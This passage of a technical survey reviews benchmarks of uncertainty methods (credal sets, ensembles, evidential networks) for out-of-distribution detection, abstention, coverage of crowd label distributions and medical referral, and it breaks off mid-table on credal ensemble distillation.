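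Some of this spread comes from methods that failed. A variant of the posterior network had an AUROC of 0.220 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, which means its score was usually higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Its training probably went wrong, since its AUARC was only 0.888 while every other method reached at least 0.979. But leaving out the worst method in each family doesn't change the pattern. On ImageNet, the remaining credal methods still differ by 0.052 on near-OOD images, more than twice the gap between the two best methods.

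The family averages would also be misleading, because the families contain different kinds of methods. Four of the six credal methods train about ten full networks, which takes about 25 hours on ImageNet. Many of the distribution methods train only one, which takes about 3 hours. Efficient credal prediction is an exception among the credal methods because it uses one network. It sets bounds on each class's probability by calculating how far the network's predicted probabilities could change before the fit to the training data became implausible. Its poor results suggest that the other credal methods benefit mainly from having ten networks.

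Two distribution methods show how much separate training matters. In a sub-ensemble, ten final layers share one backbone, so they all receive the same features. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the sub-ensemble's mutual information detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.502, no better than chance, while ten separate networks reached 0.901. The credal Bayesian network has a similar advantage over ordinary variational inference, because it trains ten networks instead of one. Its AUROC on near-OOD ImageNet tests is 0.800 against 0.748, but a fair test of its credal set would also score the same ten networks as a distribution.

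The evidential methods did worse than a single ordinary network on all six results. Hofman and colleagues see this as support for the theoretical criticism of how these methods represent epistemic uncertainty. That criticism cannot fully explain the results, because the methods also did worse on abstention, which the benchmark scores by total or aleatoric uncertainty. Their training seems to harm the predicted probabilities themselves. CDEC, which the benchmark does not include, is based on posterior networks. Their AUROC of 0.547 on near-OOD ImageNet images makes it doubtful that CDEC would work well with a thousand classes.

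The benchmark supports some of the results by Löhr and colleagues and contradicts one. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on CIFAR-100, the credal wrapper has an AUROC of 0.916 in one study and 0.918 in the other, and relative likelihood has AUROCs of 0.916 and 0.917. But networks labelled CreNet score 0.912 in the earlier study and 0.753 in the later one. The earlier paper cites credal deep ensembles as the source of CreNet, while the later one cites a different paper on interval networks and does not describe how it implemented the method. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against credal deep ensembles.

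Three of the benchmark's authors also proposed the relative-likelihood ensemble. This ensemble has the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet, 0.006 above the credal wrapper, but scores slightly below the wrapper on the other three OOD results.

### Why the abstention scores differ

The credal wrapper uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble, but its AUARC on ImageNet is 0.930, compared with 0.935 for the ensemble. Most of this loss seems to come from the score used to rank images. Credal ensembling trains its ten members in the same way as the deep ensemble and also predicts with their average, but it ranks images by the highest entropy in the hull instead of the entropy of the average, and its AUARC is 0.931. The wrapper's intersection probability and looser intervals seem to account for at most 0.001 of the loss.

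This fits the fact that one unusually uncertain network can raise the highest entropy in a credal set even if the other nine confidently agree on the right class. Shaker and Hüllermeier found no such disadvantage with random forests, but they used a much smaller credal set that stayed close to the average.

The relative-likelihood ensemble loses more, and its AUARC is the same as the single network's. It predicts with only its best-fitting member, so it does not get the accuracy gained by averaging ten networks. A user could keep its credal set for OOD detection and still predict with the average.

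Only six of the 23 methods beat the single network at abstention on ImageNet. One reason may be how Hofman and colleagues built their ensembles. All their ImageNet networks start from the same pretrained weights and train for 20 more epochs, so they differ only because of randomness in those epochs. Ensemble members that start from different random weights would probably disagree more.

Adjusting a single network's outputs can affect results as much as replacing it with a deep ensemble of ten. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores of a trained network by one number, which cannot change the predicted class. It lowered AUARC on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914, so the change must come from the order in which the model rejects images. This drop is larger than the gain from replacing the single network with the deep ensemble. Temperature scaling also raised near-OOD AUROC to 0.788, above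 the deep ensemble's 0.783, although a rescaled softmax output contains no separate information about epistemic uncertainty.

### Four measures on the same ten networks

Hofman and colleagues repeated their tests on the distribution methods with two other measures based on scoring rules, LWV (from the Brier score, a form of squared error) and the zero-one score. The credal wrapper uses the same networks as the deep ensemble, so the table also includes its Hdiff results. All values are AUROC, and those for LWV and the zero-one score are averages over the individual test sets.

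| Measure | Near OOD, CIFAR-10 | Far OOD, CIFAR-10 | Near OOD, ImageNet | Far OOD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.799 | 0.845 | 0.722 | 0.758 |
| LWV (Brier) | 0.893 | 0.920 | 0.746 | 0.791 |
| MI (entropy) | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Hdiff (credal wrapper) | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The zero-one score fails because it is zero whenever all ten networks predict the same class, which happens on most images, familiar or unfamiliar. If the networks agreed on the class of 90 per cent of familiar images and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones, for example, both images would score zero in 36 per cent of familiar-unfamiliar pairs, and these pairs would count as ties. In another 4 per cent, only the familiar image would have a positive score, so the pair would be in the wrong order. AUROC therefore could not exceed 78 per cent, even if every other pair were in the right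 order. The drop is larger for methods whose members rarely disagree about the class. For Monte Carlo dropout tested on CIFAR-100, AUROC falls from 83.8 per cent with entropy to 60.8 per cent with the zero-one score.

On ImageNet, replacing MI with LWV lowers near-OOD AUROC by 0.037, while replacing MI with Hdiff raises it by 0.017. Scoring the deep ensemble by LWV instead of MI would therefore increase the credal wrapper's lead from 0.017 to 0.054. Hofman and colleagues conclude that researchers should state a benchmark's measure as explicitly as its method.

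The choice of scoring rule affects abstention for some methods, although the paper describes the three rules as nearly interchangeable. The deep ensemble's AUARC on ImageNet lies between 0.932 and 0.935 under all three, but the sub-ensemble's rises from 0.902 with entropy to 0.925 with the zero-one score. That increase would move the sub-ensemble from one of the worst results in the benchmark to almost the level of the single network. The zero-one score works here because the benchmark ranks images by total uncertainty, which for this score is one minus the highest average probability and does not disappear when the networks agree.

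The wrapper's success with Hdiff is mostly compatible with the shared-prediction study, even though Hdiff came last there in every abstention test and both ship tests. The benchmark uses Hdiff only for OOD detection, where it scores the deep ensemble with MI. Wang and colleagues also found that Hdiff beat MI in both of their tests with CIFAR-10 networks. GH scored highest in both tests, so Hdiff can be better than MI without being the best choice, but Hofman and colleagues did not apply GH or WD to their ensemble.

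The two tests on ship photographs remain an exception, since MI led Hdiff in both. The deep ensembles there had five members instead of ten, and nobody has tested whether a larger ensemble would change the result.

The quality of the networks matters much more than this disagreement. With MI, Wang and colleagues' deep ensembles for CIFAR-10 had an average AUROC of 0.782 on house numbers, while those of Hofman and colleagues had 0.948. Both used a ResNet-18. Hofman and colleagues trained ten members per ensemble instead of five and adapted the first layers to small images, but the published results do not show how much either change contributed. The difference of 0.166 is about five times the largest average gap between MI and Hdiff in either study, which was 0.032 on the corrupted ship photographs.

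The benchmark also provides some evidence on whether the looseness of interval sets affects the scores, which the shared-prediction study left open. The credal wrapper uses intervals and credal ensembling uses the hull, but both measure uncertainty with Hdiff. Their AUROCs differ by at most 0.003, even with a thousand classes. The choice of region therefore seems to matter little for Hdiff, though it could affect GH and MMI differently.

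### Advice for practitioners

Hofman and colleagues expect methods to rank differently on selective prediction and OOD detection, because abstention tests total uncertainty on familiar data, while OOD detection tests the response to unfamiliar data. For a single task, they suggest the method that performs best on it. For good results on several tasks, including active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labelled, they recommend deep ensembles.

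One suggested method for users who can use only one network is deep deterministic uncertainty, which fits a Gaussian to the network's internal features for each class and treats images whose features fall in sparse regions as unfamiliar. It does well on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.899 on near-OOD images and 0.935 on far-OOD images. But on ImageNet its near-OOD AUROC is 0.681, well below the unmodified network's 0.777. A user who expects unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones would be better off with the unmodified network or temperature scaling.

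A user who has trained a deep ensemble already has everything the credal wrapper needs, although the advice above treats the two as alternatives. The ensemble's AUARC of 0.935 on ImageNet comes from the average prediction and its entropy, and the wrapper's far-OOD AUROC of 0.828 comes from Hdiff, which is computed from the same ten outputs.

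## Tests against known label distributions

Abstention and OOD detection test only rankings, so neither can show that a credal set or a second-order distribution has the right width. Suppose that for every input, a user moves each network's prediction nine tenths of the way towards the networks' average. LWV falls to a hundredth of its value, while WD, GH and MMI fall to a tenth. All four measures still rank the inputs in the same order, so AUROC and AUARC don't change. But for the blurred photograph in the earlier sections, the interval for cat shrinks from [0.5, 0.7] to [0.59, 0.61]. If the true probability of cat is 0.55, only the original interval contains it.

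### Votes as a stand-in for the true probabilities

Checking the width of a credal set requires the true class probabilities, which a data set with one label per image does not contain. Researchers can approximate them by asking many people to label the same image. CIFAR-10H adds 511,400 labels from 2,571 crowdworkers to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per image. If 40 of 51 workers call an image a cat, 8 a dog and 3 a deer, its label distribution is 0.78 cat, 0.16 dog and 0.06 deer.

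Whether such votes can serve as the true label distribution depends on what the network is supposed to predict. If it should predict what a photograph shows, the true probability of "cat" for a photograph of a cat is 1, however many workers mistake it for a dog, and their disagreement reflects their own lack of knowledge. Hofman and colleagues instead take the learner's standpoint, treating the labelling as part of the process that generates the data and leaving aside the annotators' own uncertainty.

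Their position is convincing if the same kind of annotator supplies the training labels and the test votes. With CIFAR-10H, networks usually learn from CIFAR-10's single labels and are then tested against crowdworkers' votes, so a network could learn the training labels' probabilities perfectly and still fail to match the votes. The position is also easier to accept when the class is itself a judgement, such as the quality of a medical scan, than when the image shows an animal of a definite species.

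Even a suitable group of annotators is only a sample. If a random annotator has a 0.7 chance of answering "cat", the share of "cat" votes has a standard error of 0.06 with 51 votes and 0.12 with 15. One worker's habits can also affect many images, since CIFAR-10H workers supplied an average of about 200 labels each.

### Coverage and efficiency

Löhr and colleagues evaluate credal sets with two numbers. Coverage is the share of test images whose label distribution lies in the credal set. Efficiency measures how narrow the sets are. For one image with K classes it is

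1 − (1/K) Σ_k (U_k − L_k)

where L_k and U_k are the lowest and highest probabilities of class k. The blurred photograph's intervals have widths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so its efficiency is 0.77.

Coverage and efficiency are each easy to maximise alone. The set of all distributions has coverage 1 and efficiency 0, while a single prediction has efficiency 1 and usually coverage near 0. Löhr and colleagues therefore call one method better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. If one method has higher coverage and the other has higher efficiency, they don't rank them.

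A useful baseline ignores the images. For example, it could return the set of all distributions for a random 12 per cent of images and an arbitrary single prediction for the rest, which would give an efficiency of 0.88 and a coverage of at least 0.12. If a credal method's coverage and efficiency add up to less than 1, a baseline of this kind with the same average set width would cover more images.

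Efficiency is hard to compare between data sets, because classes to which every network gives a probability near zero have narrow intervals, which raise efficiency. If the networks' predictions differ only for cat and dog, and both intervals have a width of 0.5, efficiency is 0.5 with two classes but 0.9 with ten.

### How often credal sets contain the label distribution

Hofman and colleagues tested credal ensembling, the credal wrapper and relative-likelihood ensembles on three image collections with several labels per image. Each method used ten ResNet-50 networks and was tested on a fifth of the images.

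- MiceBone contains 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres in mouse bone, in three classes, with about 15 labels per image on average.
- QualityMRI contains 310 magnetic resonance images in two quality classes.
- Synthetic contains 15,000 generated images of a coloured circle or ellipse in six classes, some of which deliberately fall between two classes.

The table shows coverage for the convex hull and for the interval credal set of the same networks, with a tolerance of 0.005.

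| Data set and method | Hull coverage | Interval coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone, credal ensembling | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.877 |
| MiceBone, credal wrapper | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.862 |
| MiceBone, relative likelihood | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.843 |
| QualityMRI, credal ensembling | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.870 |
| QualityMRI, credal wrapper | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.874 |
| QualityMRI, relative likelihood | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.331 |
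| Synthetic, credal ensembling | 0.230 | 0.305 | 0.880 |
| Synthetic, credal wrapper | 0.213 | 0.296 | 0.880 |
| Synthetic, relative likelihood | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.912 |

On MiceBone, even the looser interval sets do not contain the label distribution for more than 95 per cent of images. With sets of the same average width, the baseline that ignores the images would cover the label distributions of at least three times as many images. The interval sets are too narrow for the networks' errors. The average prediction in credal ensembling has a mean total variation distance of 0.219 from the votes, or about 0.15 per class, but the average interval is only 0.12 wide.

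Noise in the votes explains some of these failures. Suppose experts would choose a class 70 per cent of the time, and the credal set gives it an interval from 0.64 to 0.76, centred on the true value. With 15 votes, the class's share falls within the interval only if it receives 10 or 11 votes, which happens 42 per cent of the time. With 51 votes, the share falls within the interval 64 per cent of the time. Measured coverage can therefore be far below true coverage when the sets are narrow, but noise alone is unlikely to push it below 5 per cent.

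The relative-likelihood ensemble has much higher coverage on QualityMRI, 0.833, but its intervals have an average width of 0.67. If the vote shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1, intervals of this width placed without regard to the images would contain two thirds of them. The intervals may be this wide because the method initializes every network to be certain of one class, and QualityMRI has only about 220 training images to correct this. On Synthetic, which has almost 11,000, the same method has the narrowest sets and the lowest coverage.

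By the rule of Löhr and colleagues, the table contains only two clear wins, both for credal ensembling over the credal wrapper, on MiceBone and Synthetic. Both methods train ordinary ensembles, and the table evaluates the hull and the intervals for each, so their rows would be identical if they had used the same networks. The differences must therefore come from separate training runs, and they provide little evidence about the two constructions. On QualityMRI, the gap between 0.267 and 0.233 amounts to about two images.

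Credal ensembling and the wrapper were among the best OOD detectors in the benchmarks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Those benchmarks used different networks and images from the tests against label distributions, so they do not show that a single trained model can detect OOD inputs well while its credal sets fail to contain the label distributions. But making all the sets uniformly narrower would not have changed how measures such as GH and MMI rank the inputs, so a high AUROC is not evidence that credal sets contain the true probabilities. On CIFAR-10H, Hofman and colleagues found that credal methods gained coverage only by making their sets larger.

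### A test for data with one label per image

The calibration test by Jürgens and colleagues, introduced in an earlier section, needs only one label per image. Its null hypothesis is that some weighting of the members, which may vary from image to image, gives calibrated predictions. The test works as follows:

1. On one part of the data, a small network learns which weights to give the members for each image. Its loss combines a proper scoring rule with an estimate of the calibration error.
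2. On the remaining data, the tester combines the predictions using these weights and estimates their calibration error, which is the test statistic.
3. The tester draws artificial labels from the combined predictions, which are calibrated for these labels by construction, and recomputes the statistic. A hundred repetitions show how large it becomes by chance.
4. The tester rejects the hypothesis if the statistic for the real labels is above the 95th percentile of the artificial results.

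One version of the statistic uses squared distance:

CE₂ = ( E ‖f(X) − P(Y | f(X))‖² )^½

Here f(X) is the combined prediction and P(Y | f(X)) contains the class frequencies among images with that prediction, estimated by smoothing over similar predictions. Another version uses the KL divergence.

The loss includes a scoring rule because uninformative predictions can be calibrated. If half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, predicting (0.5, 0.5) every time is calibrated. A credal set that contained only this prediction would pass the test, even if every photograph were unambiguous, so that the set never contained the true distribution.

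In simulations with ten classes and ten members, the test wrongly rejected a true hypothesis about as often as the chosen significance level allows. An earlier test by Mortier and colleagues, which used the same weights for all inputs, rejected too rarely. In some two-class simulations, the new test rejected true hypotheses more often than the significance level allows, because weights learned on separate data may not be the best available. The same can happen with real images, so a rejection may mean only that the small network failed to find a calibrated combination.

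Jürgens and colleagues then tested deep ensembles of ten networks and sets of ten dropout passes. The table shows the p-values for the learned weights, and values below 0.05 lead to rejection.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10, KL | CIFAR-10, squared | CIFAR-100, KL | CIFAR-100, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ensemble | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, dropout rate 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
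| ResNet-18, dropout rate 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| VGG-19, ensemble | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| VGG-19, dropout rate 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19, dropout rate 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

The test rejects two of the eight results for ensembles and ten of the sixteen for dropout. Accuracy does not reliably predict whether a network passes. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with a dropout rate of 0.5 passes with only 51 per cent accuracy, while both VGG-19 dropout networks fail with about 90 per cent.

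The test result depends heavily on the choice of statistic. For the ResNet-18 ensemble on CIFAR-100, the p-value is 1.00 with the KL version and 0.00 with the squared version. A p-value of 1.00 is suspicious because it means the real labels matched the predictions better than labels drawn from those predictions did. For calibrated predictions, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KL version may therefore overlook some kinds of miscalibration, such as predictions that are too cautious.

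Jürgens and colleagues also ran the test with equal weights, which give the average prediction of the second-order distribution. The decision matched the one with learned weights in all 24 cases. So when a set's average failed the test, the set also failed when the weights could pick any point in the hull for each image. This may be partly because the learned combinations stayed close to the average, since their accuracies were within 0.004 of the average prediction's accuracy.

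### Credal sets with a coverage guarantee

Javanmardi and colleagues determine the width of credal sets from observed label distributions rather than from disagreement between networks. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate how large a set must be.

Suppose a user has one trained network and 99 calibration images with known label distributions, and wants 90 per cent coverage. For each image, the user measures the total variation distance between the network's prediction and the label distribution, then takes the 90th smallest distance, say 0.25. The credal set for a new image consists of all distributions within 0.25 of its prediction. If the prediction for cat, dog and fox is (0.60, 0.23, 0.17), the probability of cat within the set ranges from 0.35 to 0.85.

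The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but its sets are then large. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. Javanmardi and colleagues report that on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs each labelled by many people, their sets contained the label distribution with high probability.

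The label distributions for calibration are expensive to collect. If they come from votes, the argument guarantees coverage of the votes a new image would receive, not of the underlying probabilities. The guarantee also requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not apply to OOD inputs.

Coverage holds only on average over images. For example, a method that always covers the easy 80 per cent of images and half of the ambiguous ones reaches 90 per cent. Hofman and colleagues measured a similar effect for ordinary conformal prediction, which returns sets of classes. On MiceBone, four versions of the method included a randomly drawn annotator's label for about 90 per cent of images, as intended. But the classes in the set received at least 90 per cent of the votes for only 74 to 79 per cent of images, and for 61 to 64 per cent on Synthetic.

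Good coverage is neither necessary nor sufficient for good OOD detection. Even guaranteed coverage isn't sufficient here, because the distance of 0.25 is the same for every image and the credal set therefore depends only on the network's prediction. A familiar image and an unfamiliar one with the same prediction get the same set, so any credal measure scores them equally.

The Dirichlet version of the method (see the section on theory) can give credal sets of different widths to images with the same average prediction. Each set contains every distribution whose likelihood is at least a certain fraction of the maximum. The calibration images determine this minimum fraction. A flat Dirichlet distribution gives a larger set than a sharply peaked one.

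### Testing the weights of a second-order distribution

A second-order distribution also assigns weights to the candidate label distributions, so a full test has to check those weights as well as whether the truth lies within the candidates' range. In the 2024 study described in the section on theory, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues compared evidential networks with the predictions of ordinary networks retrained on resampled data. Those predictions form a second-order distribution, so the comparison covers both the weights and the range.

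However, the reference measures how much predictions vary with the training data, not how far they are from the truth. Suppose the true probability of cat is 0.5 but every retrained network predicts between 0.68 and 0.72. An evidential network that reproduces this range would match the reference perfectly but miss the true probability, and one with a range wide enough to include 0.5 would match the reference less well. A network that passed this test could therefore have very low coverage.

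Label distributions make it possible to test the weights against the votes. With two classes, one suitable score is the energy score. It is the average distance between the members' predictions and the observed vote share v, minus half the average distance between pairs of members:

(1/M) Σ_m |p_m − v| − (1/2M²) Σ_m Σ_n |p_m − p_n|

Lower values are better. The table shows these values for the two ensembles from the section on measures. The clustered ensemble predicts 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the split ensemble predicts 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8.

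| Vote share | Clustered | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.096 |
| 0.8 | 0.204 | 0.156 |

Both ensembles have the credal set [0.2, 0.8], so they have the same coverage and efficiency in both cases. The energy score gives the clustered ensemble the better result when the votes are evenly divided, and the split ensemble the better result when they are not. Over many images, it rewards forecasters for reporting weights that match their beliefs about v. No score based on one label per image can strictly reward this, but here each image provides a noisy observation of the class probabilities themselves.

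None of these tests scores the weights of a second-order distribution and the width of a credal set on a common scale. Coverage and efficiency do not depend on the weights. The calibration test with equal weights and Hofman and colleagues' measurement of distance from the votes both evaluate only the average prediction. The energy score cannot be applied to a credal set, which has no weights.

The conformal method comes closest to treating the representations equally, because a user can build sets with the same guaranteed coverage from a single prediction, an ensemble's range or a second-order distribution, and then compare their sizes. But the method turns every representation into a credal set before this comparison, so the weights in a second-order distribution can help only by making the set smaller.

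## Abstention and out-of-distribution flagging in applied systems

Most applied studies of abstention come from medicine, where a model can refer an uncertain image to a specialist. Two older benchmarks, one on tumour slides and one on eye scans, tested how well referral works when the equipment or patients differ from those in the training data. Both tested only methods that represent uncertainty with probability distributions.

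### Tumour slides from unfamiliar scanners

In *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023) divided the 50 annotated Camelyon17 slides by hospital. In their harder split, which the shared-prediction study later adopted, the test hospitals use scanner brands that are missing from the training data. They compared an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of an image. They also built an ensemble of each and trained everything five times. The models rejected the tiles with the lowest top-class probability. The table shows AUARC, calculated from the average of the accuracies on tumour and normal tiles.

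| Method | Familiar scanners, single | Familiar scanners, ensemble | Other scanners, single | Other scanners, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.9057 | 0.9184 | 0.9402 | 0.9639 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.8864 | 0.9048 | 0.9609 | 0.9625 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.9321 | 0.9332 | 0.9607 | 0.9547 |
| Variational inference | 0.8948 | 0.8958 | 0.9643 | 0.9739 |

A hospital that chose its method by results on familiar scanners would have picked the augmentation ensemble, which ranked seventh of eight on unfamiliar scanners. The variational ensemble ranked first on unfamiliar scanners but only sixth on familiar ones. Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that no method is best throughout, though ensembles usually improve on single models. The first and last methods differ by 0.034 on unfamiliar scanners, far more than WD and GH ever differ in the shared-prediction study's test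 on the same split.

Accuracy rose fastest at low rejection rates and often levelled off at a rejection rate of around 20 per cent. Many of the most uncertain tiles lay at the borders of tumours, where the annotations are least reliable. Some of the errors the models avoided by abstaining may therefore have been errors in the labels.

Pathologists diagnose whole slides rather than tiles, so Mehrtens and colleagues also predicted a genetic marker for 60 slides of colorectal cancer. Rejecting uncertain slides again improved accuracy, but at a rejection rate of 50 per cent only 30 slides remain, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

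### Eye scans from another country

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 35,126 images from the American EyePACS collection to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The networks classify whether the disease is at least moderate, the point at which guidelines recommend seeing an ophthalmologist. Test images with the highest entropy of the average prediction were referred. The researchers used this measure of total uncertainty because both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to errors.

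In one experiment, the networks were trained without severe cases and tested on 3,524 of them. Accuracy rose steadily with the referral rate. Monte Carlo dropout made no errors on the retained images once it had referred about half, while a single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same.

The other experiment used 2,929 test images from India, taken with different equipment. The table shows accuracy and AUC in per cent, before and after referring 70 per cent of the images. AUC is the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one.

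| Method | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 70% referred | AUC, no referral | AUC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.2 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5 | 90.1 | 94.2 | 67.4 |
| Variational inference, ensemble | 87.0 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 94.2 |

Eleven of the twelve methods that Band and colleagues tested were more accurate on the Indian images after referring 70 per cent of them, whereas random referral leaves accuracy unchanged on average. Their conclusion that most methods failed on these images, with uncertainty no better than random referral, is therefore too harsh if the aim is accuracy. But the gains were often small. The deep ensemble gained 2.6 percentage points, compared with 7.6 on American images.

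The fall in AUC suggests a different danger, that a model can be accurate on the images it retains and still miss disease. Suppose a model retains 300 images, 290 healthy and 10 diseased, and gives them all nearly the same low disease score. Its accuracy is 96.7 per cent, but its AUC is about 50 per cent and it misses every diseased patient it didn't refer. A clinic that uses referral should therefore measure both accuracy and missed disease among the retained patients.

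The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. Before referral, the deep ensemble had a higher AUC on Indian images (94.2 per cent) than on American ones (90.3 per cent). Nearly all the methods also met the British National Health Service's minimum of 85 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity on Indian images, but only the dropout methods met it on American ones.

### Newer studies of referral

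*Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* simulates referral to a dermatologist. The model's accuracy was 92.4 per cent on all images. It rose to 95.1 per cent on the remaining images after the model referred the most uncertain 10 per cent, and to 98.2 per cent after it referred 20 per cent.

For 1,000 patients, these figures mean 76 errors without referral and 14 among the 800 patients retained. The 200 referred patients include about 62 whom the model would have misclassified and 138 whom it would have classified correctly. Referral improves the diagnoses only if dermatologists are right in more than 69 per cent of these difficult cases. If they were right in 90 per cent, accuracy for all 1,000 patients would be 96.6 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent for the retained patients alone. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease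 Detection Across Modalities* also objects that reporting only the improved accuracy leaves out the burden on clinicians.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that abstaining when a deep ensemble's entropy was high improved the retained predictions for images of the larynx and the digestive tract, both with and without a shift in image resolution. The shift simulated a change of equipment. The paper leaves to future work how endoscopists act on the cases that the model passes to them.

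In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, Monte Carlo dropout gave almost the same uncertainty for correct and incorrect predictions, so referring the most uncertain tissue tiles would not have caught the errors. The remaining errors were confusions between two types of cancer that experts also find hard to tell apart. The paper measured uncertainty as the standard deviation across passes and suggests trying entropy or mutual information instead, but neither would necessarily help if the passes agree on the wrong type of cancer.

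All these studies used stored images, and none tested referral prospectively or in a working clinic. None described a deployed system that uses credal sets, so none compared credal sets with distributions in deployment. *Neural Computing Advancements in Cardiac Imaging*, a review of heart imaging, also describes the use of uncertainty methods in clinical workflows as limited.

### Choosing a threshold and keeping it valid

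AUROC and AUARC summarise performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system must use one. Band and colleagues describe two ways to choose a referral rate from an accuracy–rejection curve. A clinic can set a target, such as 95 per cent accuracy, and find the lowest referral rate that reaches it. If its specialists can review only 20 per cent of patients, it can instead set the referral rate at 20 per cent and read the resulting accuracy from the curve.

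When patients arrive one at a time, the clinic has to turn this rate into a threshold on the uncertainty score. It will usually set the threshold using familiar images, since it may not have any unfamiliar ones yet. To flag 5 per cent of familiar images, it could score 1,000 of them and place the threshold just below the 50th highest score. It would then probably flag between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent of new familiar images. With 200 images, the range would be about 2 to 8 per cent.

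Changing equipment can cause much larger errors. Suppose the scores of familiar images are normally distributed and a new scanner raises every score by half a standard deviation. The share of flagged images rises from 5 to 12.6 per cent, so a clinic that planned for 500 reviews per 10,000 images has to do 1,260. If the scores rise by a full standard deviation, it has to do about 2,600. AUARC would not show this change, because the images stay in the same order. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* also warns that a high AUROC does not imply safe behaviour and that poorly calibrated models can make referral volumes unstable.

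Referring a fixed share of each day's images keeps the workload constant, but if the scanner breaks and every image is unusable, a system that refers the most uncertain 5 per cent still accepts the other 95 per cent. A clinic could cap its daily referrals and also raise an alarm when unusually many images exceed the original threshold.

Thresholds also depend on the number of networks in the ensemble, because both the intervals and the variance tend to grow as networks are added. A clinic that enlarges its ensemble therefore has to reset its threshold, whichever representation it uses.

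### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of a system's inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and its detector flags 60 per cent of these and 5 per cent of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 60 of the 100 OOD ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about 11 per cent of its 555 flags are correct.

The effect of a higher AUROC depends on where the detector improves. If scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector above has an AUROC of 0.910. The table compares an increase of 0.01 in AUROC with two other changes.

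| Case | OOD inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 60 | 495 | 10.8% |
| AUROC higher by 0.01 | 63 | 495 | 11.4% |
| Threshold set for 1% false alarms | 33 | 99 | 25.2% |
| 10% of inputs OOD | 600 | 450 | 57.1% |

An increase of 0.01 is about as large as the larger differences between WD and GH in the shared-prediction study. In this example, the detector would find three more OOD inputs in every 10,000 inputs. If the whole improvement occurred at false-alarm rates above 5 per cent, it would find no additional ones. If the improvement were spread evenly over the rates below 5 per cent, detection would rise to 80 per cent, but 86 per cent of the flags would still be false.

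The right threshold depends on how the harm of missing an OOD input compares with the effort of a review, which AUROC does not measure. Loosening the original detector's threshold from 1 to 5 per cent false alarms finds about 27 more OOD inputs but requires about 423 more reviews, so it is worthwhile only if missing an OOD input is worse than doing about 16 reviews. That might be true of a missed tumour but not of a mislabelled holiday photograph.

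### Running costs

Running the networks usually takes most of the compute, and it takes the same amount for both representations if they use the same predictions. The table lists the compute required by typical set-ups from the studies above and by a single-model credal method.

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout or variational inference | 1 | 10 |
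| Deep ensemble, scored as a distribution or a credal set | 5 | 5 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks (Band and colleagues) | 3 | 15 |
| Distilled credal network | 6 | 1 |

With more than two classes, computing the final score takes one numerical search per image with the WD measure and two with Hdiff. Computing GH exactly is impractical when there are many classes.

The last row of the table refers to credal ensemble distillation, which trains one network to imitate the credal set of an ensemble. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. For C classes, the network outputs 2C + 1 numbers, which are the intersection probability p_k and interval width w_k of each class, and the share β that they have in common. The user recovers the bounds from

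L_k = p_k − β w_k, U_k = p_k + (1 − β) w_k

and clips them to lie between 0 and 1.

The training loss adds the cross-entropy between the two intersection probabilities to the squared errors in the widths and in β. During training, the ensemble's class scores are divided by 2.5, which makes its predictions less extreme, so the distilled network learns the widths of these softened predictions rather than those of the ensemble's usual output.

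The method was tested with networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers (SVHN) and corrupted photographs. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The third column is for an ordinary network that outputs a single softmax vector and was distilled from the ensemble's average prediction.

| Network and test | Ensemble, MI | Ensemble, entropy | Distilled softmax, entropy | Distilled credal set, Hdiff |
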